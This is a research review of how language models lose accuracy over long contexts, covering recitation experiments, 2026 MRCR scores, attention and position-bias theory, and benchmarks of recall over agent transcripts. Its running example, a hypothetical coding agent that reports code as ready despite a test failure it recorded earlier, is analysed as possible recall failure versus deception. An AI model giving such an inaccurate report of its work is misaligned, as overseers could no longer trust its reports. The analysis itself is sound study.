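Mistral could recite the 50 values in 99% of the long inputs but added three of them correctly in only 2%. Llama recited MMLU questions equally well with and without the added text, but its accuracy dropped by 24 points with it. Retrieval was sometimes imperfect, with Mistral scoring 68.5% on MMLU, but accuracy fell more than recitation in seven of the eight rows, often by a wide margin.

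This argument has a gap because the recitation prompt told the model which labelled sections to copy, while the ordinary prompt did not. A model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it when solving the problem, so the recitation scores show only that it could have found the evidence.

Du and colleagues' other experiments narrow this gap. They first replaced the essays with blank space, which has almost nothing to confuse with the evidence. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on variable summation, though only 7 on GSM8K. They then moved the blank space before the evidence, so that the question came right after the evidence. The losses at 30,000 tokens were smaller, from 7 to 20 points for Llama and from 8 to 17 for Mistral. Finally, they put the added text back between the evidence and the question but blocked the models from using it, so only the distance between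 the two differed from the short version. Llama's accuracy on variable summation still fell by 50 points and Mistral's by 34.

With everything else blocked, neither model could have picked the wrong passage, so something about the length or distance itself made them worse at using the right one. Du and colleagues link this to training that exposes models to some distances far more than others. But they ran each experiment only once, and the data are noisy. With the added text blocked, Llama did worse on variable summation at 26,000 tokens than at 30,000.

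### How far the 13.9% to 85% figure reaches

The abstract gives the loss as 13.9% to 85%, and other papers have repeated the range. Chen and colleagues, in their work on compaction, cite it as the reported size of context rot in general. Both ends of the range match percentage-point drops for the two small models. Llama fell 85 points on variable summation, from 96.0% to 11.0%, and Mistral lost 13.9 points on MMLU with 7,500 added tokens. The range leaves out the mildest results, such as Llama's 5.4-point loss on GSM8K at that length.

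The larger commercial models held up much better, at least when the added text was blank space. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o still got every variable summation right and lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on GSM8K. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests missing or badly formatted answers more than poor reasoning. The Claude figures may also be unreliable because the model version differs between the paper's text and its table, and the table has identical numbers for two different tasks.

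Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite from long inputs. The central claim, that accuracy drops even when retrieval is perfect, therefore rests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These results are enough to show that such a failure exists, but not to estimate its size in a current coding agent.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues, in contrast, that question answering is limited by finding the relevant fact rather than using it. It adapts NoLiMa to inputs of 10,000 to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle that supports its answer. This separates the two failures better than testing recitation in a separate run, because the citation and the answer come from the same attempt. When the answer is wrong, a correct citation suggests that the model found the fact but failed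 to use it, and a wrong citation suggests that it failed to find the fact.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Du and colleagues made the evidence as easy to find as they could by putting it in one labelled block at the start of the input. NoLiMa hides a single sentence in the text of books, and that sentence shares few words with the question. Failures to find the evidence will cause most of the errors when it is hard to find, but the errors that remain when it is easy to find must have another cause. This fits the experiments that moved a fact within the context, where much of the damage also seemed to come from failures to find the fact.

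Suppose a test run fails at turn 70, and at turn 150 someone asks the agent to quote the result. If the agent can't, it has failed to find the fact. If it quotes the failure correctly but still concludes that the code is ready, it has found the fact and used it badly. The second case looks worse because the agent seems to know about the problem and ignore it. But Du and colleagues showed that this can happen in a small model with no motive to mislead anyone, on a task as neutral as adding three numbers. Quoting the failure correctly is therefore weaker evidence of deception than it seems.

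Du and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it only the copied text and the question in a new prompt. When the original input included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER's document questions. A coding agent could do something similar by first listing every test result and then writing its report from the list alone. This would help only if the list were complete, and models can leave items out, as Yi did on RULER.

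### Scores of the 2026 models

Developers now often report MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) scores as a measure of long-context ability. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, and it has to reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight such requests. This is harder than finding one odd sentence, and it resembles an agent's problem of telling the third test run from the seventh.

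OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for that model, gives scores for Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on the two longest ranges. CodingFleet, a blog that takes its figures from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, has scores for earlier 2026 models:

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
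| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 59.2% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | – | – | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 26.3% | 32.2% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

In the longest range, OpenAI's scores rose from 36.6% to 96.3% over these four models. Astra's score on this test still drops above half a million tokens, but by less than 4 points. Willison suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the standing problems with long inputs. That looks right for this kind of retrieval, if tests outside the company confirm the numbers.

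OpenAI ran the test on its own published version of the benchmark and reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Users may get lower scores at lower settings. The launch page has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page now refers readers to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Results for Claude Opus are less consistent. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, up from about 18.5% for an earlier version, but CodingFleet reports only 32.2% for the newer Opus 4.7. Both figures are second-hand, so it is unclear whether the newer model is worse at this task or the two tests used different settings. Small differences in the table also mean little. GPT-5.5 scored higher at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens than at half that length, which is more likely to be noise than a real advantage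 of longer inputs.

The 150,000-token coding run falls in the 128,000 to 256,000 token range, where the earlier 2026 models scored from 59.2% to 87.5%. So models that people were using for long coding tasks this year had trouble telling similar items apart at that length. The scores can't be converted into a rate of false reports, because an agent that misses a result can still get it from a later note or a rerun.

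GraphWalks, another test that OpenAI released, isolates the effect of length less well. The model receives a network of connected codes and must use a systematic search to list those reachable from a starting point. Longer inputs contain larger networks, which makes the search itself harder. Chroma notes that this makes a drop in performance difficult to attribute to length. Astra's launch page reports no GraphWalks score.

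MRCR tests whether a model can find and copy the right item when the question describes it directly. A model with a perfect score could still lose accuracy in long contexts when the question shares no words with the fact, as NoLiMa measures, or even after it has the fact, as Du and colleagues measured. Losses can differ widely between such tests. At the same lengths, the small Qwen models lost about 10 points on a RULER task and half or more of their score on NoLiMa.

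## Why position and length matter: attention and training

When the coding agent writes its report at turn 150, the failed test at turn 70 can affect the wording only through attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. The arithmetic of attention explains why a longer context can weaken the influence of any one fact. The effect of position is harder to explain, and researchers disagree on how much of it comes from model design and how much from training.

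### Attention as a weighted average

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, it computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token that the current one can attend to. The dot product of the query and the key of token $j$ is a score $z_j$, which is high when the two match. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values $v_j$ under those weights:

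$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Because the weights add up to 1, every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token carries the needed fact and scores $d$ points above $n$ other tokens, which all have the same score. The weight of the needed token is then

$$a = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n}.$$

| Competing tokens | Weight with a lead of 8 | Weight with a lead of 10.3 |
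|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Solving for the lead gives $d = \ln n + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, so $d$ has to grow as $\ln n$ to hold the weight constant. Ten times as much text requires a lead 2.3 points larger. That increase is modest, and a well-trained model may achieve it over a wide range of lengths. But the lead can't grow forever, because queries and keys of limited size can only produce scores of limited size.

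The two columns also show that losing 2.3 points of lead reduces the fact's weight as much as making the text ten times longer. If a question that shares no words with the fact produces a weaker match, and so a smaller lead, dilution would explain why NoLiMa's indirect questions fail at lengths where direct ones still work.

Distractors take far more attention weight than ordinary text. A token that scores one point below the needed one, and 7 points above the rest, has $e^7$, or about 1,100, times the weight of an ordinary token. Twenty such tokens take as much weight as about 22,000 ordinary ones. In the coding run, twenty lines about tests that passed could dilute attention to the failure more than a long stretch of unrelated code would.

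The formula describes a single attention head, so it can't give an agent's rate of recall. A transformer runs many heads in every layer, and a 7-billion-parameter model such as Vicuna-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads. One head with a large lead might retrieve the fact even if the other 1,023 gave it almost no weight. A small weight may also be enough, since later layers may be able to pick out a faint but distinctive value. Information can also travel indirectly from layer to layer. Tokens in turn 71 can take in the failure from turn 70, and tokens in turn 140 can take it from turn 71, so the model can report the failure without attending to turn 70 when it writes the report.

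Dilution is not the only cause of decline. Accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues blocked text so that it received no weight and added nothing to the softmax sum.

### What favours the start and the end

A model that generates text one token at a time uses a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In a single layer, the mask doesn't favour any position for the last token, which can attend to everything, but stacking layers creates a bias towards earlier tokens. If three tokens each attend equally to all the tokens they can, the last token's vector after one layer is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer, it averages three vectors that already contain earlier tokens, so the shares of the first, second and third tokens become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

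*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. In a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. The proof assumes that the model's weights are bounded and relies on softmax never giving a permitted token an attention weight of exactly zero.

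The theorem offers an explanation for attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention in many heads although they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Other researchers had found that it stays there even when each token can attend only to a limited window before it. They also found that when every token can attend to a block of opening tokens, the whole block becomes a sink. Wu and colleagues derive both results from the mask.

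Position encodings, which give the model information about order, can pull the other way. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. The more common RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score depends on how far apart they are. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, both make attention within a layer decline with distance, RoPE much more gently. With $t$ layers and a penalty of $m$ per token, the total share is greatest at a distance of about

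$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}.$$

For 32 layers and a penalty of 0.01, the peak is about 3,200 tokens from the end. More layers move it toward the start, and a larger penalty moves it toward the end. The formula always gives a single peak, so it does not produce a U. The result for RoPE also assumes that the rotation across the whole input stays below half a turn. This assumption fails beyond roughly 31,000 tokens at the paper's rate of about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, and the coding run has 150,000 tokens.

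Two papers from early 2026 obtain a U-shape by including residual connections, which add each token's input vector to the layer's output. If each layer in the three-token example takes half from the input vector and half from attention, the shares of the first, second and third tokens after two layers are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They estimate how strongly each layer mixes in attention, predict how much each input token should influence the next word, and compare that prediction with measured influence. They measure a token's influence by how much a small change to its vector changes the output. The comparison covers ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text. To make the predicted profile match the measured one, influence would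 have to move by an average of 9% of the input's length, compared with 62% for a theory without residual connections.

The theory also predicts what happens when the attention part of every layer is made 20% weaker or stronger. In tests on six models, the influence of the first and last tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, though the changes were mostly smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero. The theory averages over attention heads, so it can't describe the few heads that might retrieve the information.

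A different objection comes from Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, who points out that a theory using mixing strengths measured in trained models can't separate design from training. He instead analyses models with random weights, in which attention is nearly uniform. With the mask alone and $H$ layers, the influence of a token a fraction $x$ of the way through the input is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

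For one layer, this equals 1 everywhere. For two layers, it is 4.6 near the start (at $x = 0.01$) and 0.69 in the middle. Residual connections add a spike at the end. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048-token inputs, the ranking of positions by measured influence matched the theory almost perfectly, and removing RoPE made almost no difference.

The U-shape that exists before training doesn't fit agents well, because the spike at the end covers only the very last token. Across the earlier tokens, predicted influence falls or stays level toward the end, so a test result 500 tokens before the report would have no advantage over one in the middle. Chowdhury reports that training spreads the spike backward over earlier tokens, so better recall of recent passages is at least partly learned. His finding about RoPE also applies only before training, when queries and keys contain no learned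 patterns for a rotation to disturb.

Rahimi and colleagues measured how much each position contributes at each layer of four trained models. The last positions gained importance with depth, while the early positions lost their advantage. The study measured something different from what Wu and colleagues' theorem describes, although the two results look opposite. By the late layers, information from early tokens may already have moved into the last token's vector, where it counts as recent. The contributions hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the words, so they reflect the model more than the text. The measurements don't show whether the model's design or its learned weights are responsible, and the inputs were only 10 or 50 words long.

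Influence and accuracy are also different measures. Both 2026 papers leave open whether their influence profiles explain failures to retrieve a fact, and results for Qwen2.5 are a reason to doubt that they do. Its profile peaks at the start and end, yet Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* that it is nearly perfect on retrieval tests. A model can evidently be influenced most by the start and end of its context when predicting ordinary text and still retrieve a single fact reliably when asked for it.

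### A curve produced by training

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that the U-shape is an adaptation to the retrieval demands of training. Some training text requires information from anywhere in the input, while some mostly requires the most recent information. To test this, they trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory.

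In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. All three models recalled nearly everything, though they tended to begin with the first items. In running span, the model had to output the last one to seven items, and it did better on those nearer the end. When trained on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models produced a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still recalled almost the whole list, but began from either end.

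The same GPT-2 design produced a flat curve after one kind of training and a U after another, so the causal mask and residual connections don't determine accuracy by themselves. Training demands don't explain everything either. Running span gives the model extra practice on the last items, but neither task gives it extra practice on the first ones, so the advantage at the start must have another cause.

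Salvatore and colleagues attribute the tendency to favour the start to processing text in one direction. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time, also favoured the start in free recall. T5, a transformer that can attend both backward and forward when reading its input, was equally likely to begin recall at any point in the list.

Disabling attention in the layers with strong attention sinks impaired free recall, most of all at the first item but also across the rest of the list, and hardly changed running span. With the same layers disabled, the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shape and recalled less at every position. Disrupting attention at other positions impaired free recall only locally. Sinks may therefore help a model use the whole input instead of merely wasting attention on the first token. Disabling whole layers is crude, however, because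 it also removes whatever else those layers do.

Another task was closer to ordinary language modelling. The model read a list of symbols, then saw a few consecutive ones again and had to fill in those that followed. Accuracy was nearly perfect whether the training questions came evenly from the whole list or mostly from the end. Training on a mixture of the two again produced a U-shaped curve, which was much shallower in Llama than in the GPT-2 models.

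The researchers chose the mixture in the lists. Their results show that such a mixture is enough to produce a U-shape, but not that web text or the training of coding agents contains such a mixture. Wu and colleagues had also found that the training data matter. Their small networks, which read eight labelled items, showed a U only if the answer in training always came first or last and the network had a position encoding. With a causal mask but no position encoding, the networks learned to favour the first position but not the last.

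### Experiments that change the attention

If biased attention causes the errors, correcting the bias should improve the answers. Two teams tried this in 2024 without retraining the models. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiments are still some of the most direct evidence that attention is part of the cause.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle* (a different Hsieh from the first author of *RULER*), gave Vicuna-7B lists of 20 passages and found that those at the start and end received more attention, even in random order. They treated the attention to a passage $x$ in place $k$ as a sum of two parts:

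$$\text{attention}(x, k) = \text{relevance}(x) + \text{bias}(k).$$

Researchers estimated the position bias by putting the same meaningless passage in each place in turn and measuring the attention it received. Subtracting this from the attention to a real passage in the same place leaves an estimate of the real passage's relevance, up to a constant. When the passage containing the answer was in the middle, it ranked in the top three only 21% of the time by raw attention, but 68% of the time after the subtraction. The model's attention often reflected the passage's relevance, but the effect of position outweighed it.

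The researchers then adjusted the attention in the last 16 layers to follow the estimated relevance. This calibration raised accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and position, with gains of 5 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle. Accuracy fell in the other two, where the answer came first and Vicuna had benefited from the bias. On the 20 Wikipedia passages, Vicuna did better when the researchers reordered the passages by the attention they received, averaging 62.9% compared with 58.1% with calibration.

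Yu and colleagues looked inside the model for the source of the bias. Each token's vector has thousands of components, called channels, and a few of these rise or fall steadily with the token's position. They traced this signal mainly to the causal mask. On the lookup task from the 2023 experiments, which uses a list of identifier pairs, they altered the mask in layers 2 to 8 of Mistral-7B so that the needed pair could not attend to anything before it, as if it came first. The model then paid more attention to the pair in layers 15 to 20 and retrieved it more often, wherever it was in the list. Attention to a pair in the middle rose almost to the level for a pair at the start.

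Changing the position encoding also affected retrieval. The model retrieved a pair near the end less often when that pair was given the first pair's position number. In a trained model, then, both the mask and the position encoding matter, even if that isn't true of an untrained one.

For a practical correction, they multiplied one channel by a factor below 1 when computing the last token's attention in the middle layers. In Vicuna-7B, a factor above 1 moved attention toward the start, and a negative factor moved it toward the end. That is good evidence that this one channel affects the bias. Results from both methods varied widely between models:

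| Method, model and test | Fact at start | In middle | At end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, Vicuna-7B, 20 passages | 71.9% → 66.4% | 47.3% → 56.2% | 50.7% → 51.8% |
| Calibration, Tulu-2-7B, 20 passages | 56.9% → 57.2% | 35.3% → 43.1% | 46.6% → 61.5% |
| Channel scaling, Vicuna-7B, 140 pairs | 98.4% → 95.4% | 0.2% → 12.6% | 0.2% → 20.4% |
| Channel scaling, Gemma-1.1-7B, 140 pairs | 98.6% → 97.6% | 62.4% → 97.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
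| Channel scaling, MPT-30B, 140 pairs | 71.4% → 99.0% | 31.6% → 48.6% | 74.0% → 69.4% |
| Channel scaling, LLaMA-2-13B, 140 pairs | 74.2% → 41.2% | 70.4% → 49.6% | 86.8% → 84.8% |

Channel scaling raised average accuracy on the pairs across five positions by up to 15.2 points, but it lowered LLaMA-2-13B's average by 17. It nearly removed the dip for Gemma. Vicuna-7B still missed most pairs outside the first position, so positional bias in that one channel can't have been its only problem. Average scores changed little on LongBench, a set of more realistic long-context tasks.

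Neither method settles the dispute about what causes the position bias. The channel gets its values from the mask, but training determines how the model uses them. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the training text, the architecture or how training adjusts the weights.

### What each explanation predicts for turn 70

Under dilution, the weight on the failed test depends on how much other text competes with it and how closely that text resembles it, not on the test's position. With 150,000 competing tokens, a head with a lead of 8 points gives the failure a weight of 0.02, and would need a lead of 11.9 points to give it a weight of 0.5. Deleting 50,000 tokens of irrelevant output should help equally whether they came before or after turn 70, and deleting the records of passed tests should help more than deleting the same amount of unrelated code.

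If the mask biases the model toward early tokens, the failure would have less influence than the user's first instructions. If the run continued to turn 700, the failure would lie a tenth of the way into the transcript instead of near the middle, so it should gain influence relative to the text that follows it, even as dilution reduced its overall weight. If the position encoding favours recent text, the failure should instead lose influence relative to later text with every turn. Comparing the failure's influence at turn 150 and at turn 700 could help distinguish the two biases, provided that the later turns neither mention the failure nor resemble it.

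If training explains the effect, whether a model recalls the failure depends on what developers rewarded. A model that often needed details from the middle of long runs during training should recall the failure well, even if a model with the same design and causal mask but different training forgets it. The strongest recent models have nearly flat accuracy curves on simple lookup, which fits this explanation better than a fixed architectural limit does, although their greater size could also explain the curves.

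The experiments described here do not directly support any of these predictions. The tests of the 2026 theories used at most 2,048 tokens, the training experiments used lists of 64 items, and the two corrections worked on inputs of about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in which a question pointed to the fact. When an agent writes a final report, the query comes partly from the words it has just written. If it has begun a sentence with "All tests", that opening may match the records of passed tests better than the record of the failure. It is not known whether this happens or how much it reduces the failure's lead, but researchers could study both in any model whose attention they can record.

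## Tests of recall over recorded agent transcripts

Knowing how well models recall transcripts helps in judging whether a coding agent forgot a failed test. Transcripts consist mostly of commands and machine output, while most of the experiments described so far used encyclopedia passages, essays and word lists. In 2026, four groups of researchers gave models the finished record of one or more runs and asked questions about it. They asked for a single fact in some questions, as in a needle test, and for a count or the current state of something in others. The second kind is closer to what an agent has to know when it writes its final report.

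### Counting and tracking

Suppose someone gives a model the transcript of the 150-turn coding run and asks how many times the agent ran the tests. The right answer is 12. The model needs only one line to tell whether a test failed at turn 70, but to count the runs it has to recognise all 12, whether the agent ran the whole suite, one file or a build script that includes the tests. It also has to exclude turns in which the agent only planned to run them.

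If the model registers each of $k$ runs with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never counts anything else, the chance of an exact count is

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^k.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $k = 12$, the chance of finding all 12 needles is 54%, so a model that finds 95% of single needles would miscount almost half the time. Real misses are probably not independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how quickly small losses add up.

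State-tracking questions, such as which tests fail now, are difficult for another reason. The model has to find the latest result for each test and check that nothing changed it afterwards, but no line in the transcript records that a result stayed the same.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AMA-Bench* from a text-based game, where the question is which actions the agent performed and how often. The correct answer lists 15 kinds of action, including 18 attempts to put an old lampshade on a table and 13 inventory checks. The transcript is only 8,384 tokens long, but almost every turn contributes to the answer.

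### Puzzle runs of up to four million tokens

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated transcripts of a guessing game, which let the researchers control both length and content. A program secretly picks one Pokémon, a creature from a video game series, from a fixed set. In each round, the player, which is also a program, queries a search tool, receives a list of candidates and makes a guess. The game then compares the guess with the target attribute by attribute. It might report that the type is right but a number is too low. Fixed rules determine every result, so the researchers know the right answer to any question about the transcript. The player has settings that make it forget clues or search carelessly so that the game lasts longer.

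The transcripts run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, doubling at each step, with 800 questions at each length. Fang and colleagues varied two other things:

- **Names.** Half the transcripts use real Pokémon names and attributes. The other half replace them with codes such as "Item_84", so a model can't rely on what it learned about Pokémon in training.
- **Tool results.** In the concise format, the search tool returns only the candidates that meet every condition, and it takes hundreds of short rounds to fill a long transcript. In the verbose format, it returns a full list for each condition, so a transcript of the same length has far fewer rounds, each with long lists.

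The questions fall into eight types. Three are about the tool results: how often an item appears in one round's result, whether it appears in both of two rounds, and which two items come right after it. Four are about the game's feedback: how many attributes of one guess were right, how often a value came up across all rounds, which round had the highest number, and how far apart two rounds are on a weighted score. For the last type, the model must work out which item appears in every list.

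Grok-4.1 still scored above 50% at 2 million tokens, the longest input tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens and scored below 40% and 30%, respectively, at a million. Open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Qwen3 series, started lower and scored near zero at a million.

The Gemini result contrasts with McKinnon's finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 needles from documents of about the same length. A model can evidently find single facts almost perfectly and still fail most questions about a long record. Some of the decline with length has a simpler cause, because questions about how often a value came up in a whole game require more counting when the game has more rounds. Questions about one round don't get harder in this way, but the averages combine both kinds.

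### How much text a question requires

Fang and colleagues explain much of the variation with a measure they call adequate context length. This is the number of tokens a model has to go through to find and combine the evidence for one question. It depends only on the transcript and the question, not on how any model answers. These are the averages for GPT-4.1, all on transcripts of 128,000 tokens:

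| Tool results | Question concerns | Tokens required | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls from 68.2% to 25.3% as the number of required tokens rises. Total transcript length can't explain the drop, because it is the same in every row. Even the most demanding questions require only about 9% of the transcript.

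However, four averages from one model can't show that the number of required tokens is the cause, and the questions also differ in kind. For example, models did especially badly when asked to name the two items that follow a given one, where a nearly correct answer is still wrong.

Long lists made questions about the lists harder but made questions about the feedback easier, because there were fewer rounds to track. A coding agent can run into both problems. If it prints the full output of a large test suite, one failure may be hard to find among thousands of similar lines. If it instead runs hundreds of small commands, each result is easy to read, but tracking what has changed since is harder.

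Replacing names with codes most clearly affected the question about which item was common to all the lists. GPT-4.1 answered it correctly roughly 30% to 40% of the time on shorter transcripts with real names, but nearly every model scored close to zero with codes. Fang and colleagues conclude that models had been using their knowledge of Pokémon instead of the record. However, the comparison changed two things at once, because codes such as "Item_84" also resemble each other more than names do, which makes them stronger distractors. In a coding run, a model could take a similar shortcut by assuming that tests pass after a sensible fix, as they often do.

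### Why memory add-ons did not help

Developers often give an agent a memory system, which stores the history outside the context window and gives the model the parts that seem relevant. Fang and colleagues compared standard RAG and three such systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) with the plain model that all four used, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The plain model did better at most transcript lengths. MemoryOS led slightly at 32,000 tokens but lost its lead as the transcripts grew. RAG's scores varied less with length but were much lower.

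The researchers suggest two reasons. Many memory systems extract facts from ordinary prose, and they miss or distort entries in structured tool output. The puzzles also require every clue, but each system retrieved only five pieces of the history per question, too few when the answer depends on fifty rounds. These failures resemble a bad compaction more than context rot, because the model never received the missing clues.

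AMA-Bench gives an example of the extraction problem. Mem0 extracted four facts from a few sentences about a man named John who likes pizza and has a dog, but none from 15 turns of an agent moving around a simulated house.

### Questions about real runs

Zhao and colleagues collected 208 transcripts of agents that browsed websites, fixed software, queried databases, played games, did simulated household tasks or researched general questions. Annotators with research experience wrote 12 questions about each transcript, and a second annotator checked them. The transcripts average about 57,500 tokens, and the longest has 997,000. In a sample of 720 questions, 72% required evidence from more than one turn, and 63% of the evidence lay between 20% and 80% of the way through the transcript.

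The questions fall into four groups. Recall questions ask what happened and when, and causal questions ask whether an action's preconditions held. State-updating questions ask how something changed between two steps. State-abstraction questions require summarizing many turns, for example to count actions or identify a pointless loop. In one web task with such a loop, an agent clicked the same link at steps 26 and 29 although nothing had changed in between.

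| Model or system | Recall | Causal | State updating | State abstraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, transcript | 77.4% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, transcript | 69.5% | 71.6% | 65.8% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, transcript | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.0% | 36.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, transcript | 58.3% | 50.9% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, transcript | 49.4% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 30.9% | 43.6% |
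| Qwen3-32B with AMA-Agent | 62.4% | 61.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B with MemoRAG | 47.1% | 55.0% | 42.6% | 36.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with HippoRAG2 | 45.8% | 50.8% | 44.0% | 35.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B with Mem0 | 20.1% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.0% |

Every model that read the transcripts did worst on state abstraction, which fits the idea that a summary or count loses accuracy with each turn it depends on. Another Qwen3-32B model graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders 93% of the time on 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, so small differences in the table mean little.

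Some of the wrong answers are not recall failures. When a transcript was too long for a model, Zhao and colleagues kept the beginning and end and cut the middle. Qwen3-32B's window held only 32,768 tokens, so for some questions it never received the evidence. They report that its accuracy on computer-generated transcripts dropped beyond 32,000 tokens, but the drop begins where the cutting begins, so it isn't good evidence of context rot. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose window of just over a million tokens could hold even the longest transcript, still answered almost half the questions incorrectly.

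In a further experiment, on a simulated game called BabyAI, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini only the few turns that contained the evidence, and it answered 46% of the questions correctly. Since there was no surrounding text, the other 54% must have been errors of understanding or reasoning, or faults in the questions or grading. Even Gemini's errors on full transcripts may therefore have causes other than length. To measure the effect of length, an experimenter needs to compare each model's score on the full transcript with its score on the relevant turns alone, as Chroma did with chat histories. The table of real runs doesn't include scores on the relevant turns alone.

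In the same experiment, replacing the raw turns with the versions that four memory systems had stored lowered accuracy to between 27% and 37%. When the systems also had to find the right pieces themselves, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%. On real runs, none of the existing memory systems matched Qwen3-32B reading the transcripts, even though some of those transcripts had their middles cut out.

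Only AMA-Agent, the researchers' own system, did better. It stores a graph of states and what caused them, and can write a short program to search the full transcript. Under its instructions, the model must count by writing a program, never from retrieved excerpts, which would give too low a count. Removing its search tools lowered AMA-Agent's average score from 57% to 44% and its state abstraction score from 47% to 31%.

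A coding agent could count its test runs the same way. A program that searches the log for test commands doesn't become less reliable as the log grows, although it can miss a command its author did not anticipate.

### Reading a history or searching it

The first LongMemEval, which Chroma used, tests memory of chats with a user. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead tests memory of web agents' past runs. Its 451 questions cover customised shopping, forum and office websites. Each question comes with about 100 or 500 transcripts of past runs, totalling roughly 25 million or 115 million tokens, which is more than any model tested here can read at once.

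A smaller pilot experiment is more relevant to context rot, because it removes the irrelevant runs. The researchers took the transcripts that contain the answer to each question, 1.4 on average, and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini in different forms:

| Evidence given | Overall | Page facts | State changes | Workflows | Known pitfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 17.1% |
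| Full transcripts in the prompt | 65.3% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 48.4% |
| Marked excerpts and notes in the prompt | 86.3% | 95.0% | 84.3% | 90.5% | 46.7% |
| Full transcripts as files, searched with Codex | 89.7% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 81.5% | 51.7% |

The model answered 66% of questions about page facts when it read the full transcripts and 99% when it could search the same transcripts as files. Evidently, it could use most of the facts once it had found them. A file search leaves most of the history outside the context window, so the model attends only to the few passages it opens.

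Neither comparison isolates that benefit, though. Some transcripts were too long for the model's window, so part of the loss in the second row may come from missing text. Codex also ran at the highest reasoning setting, while the model in the prompt experiments ran at a medium one. The reasoning setting stayed the same for the marked excerpts, but the accompanying notes may have made some answers easier. Scores on known pitfalls hardly changed with the form of the evidence, so the difficulty was probably in understanding the situation rather than finding the text.

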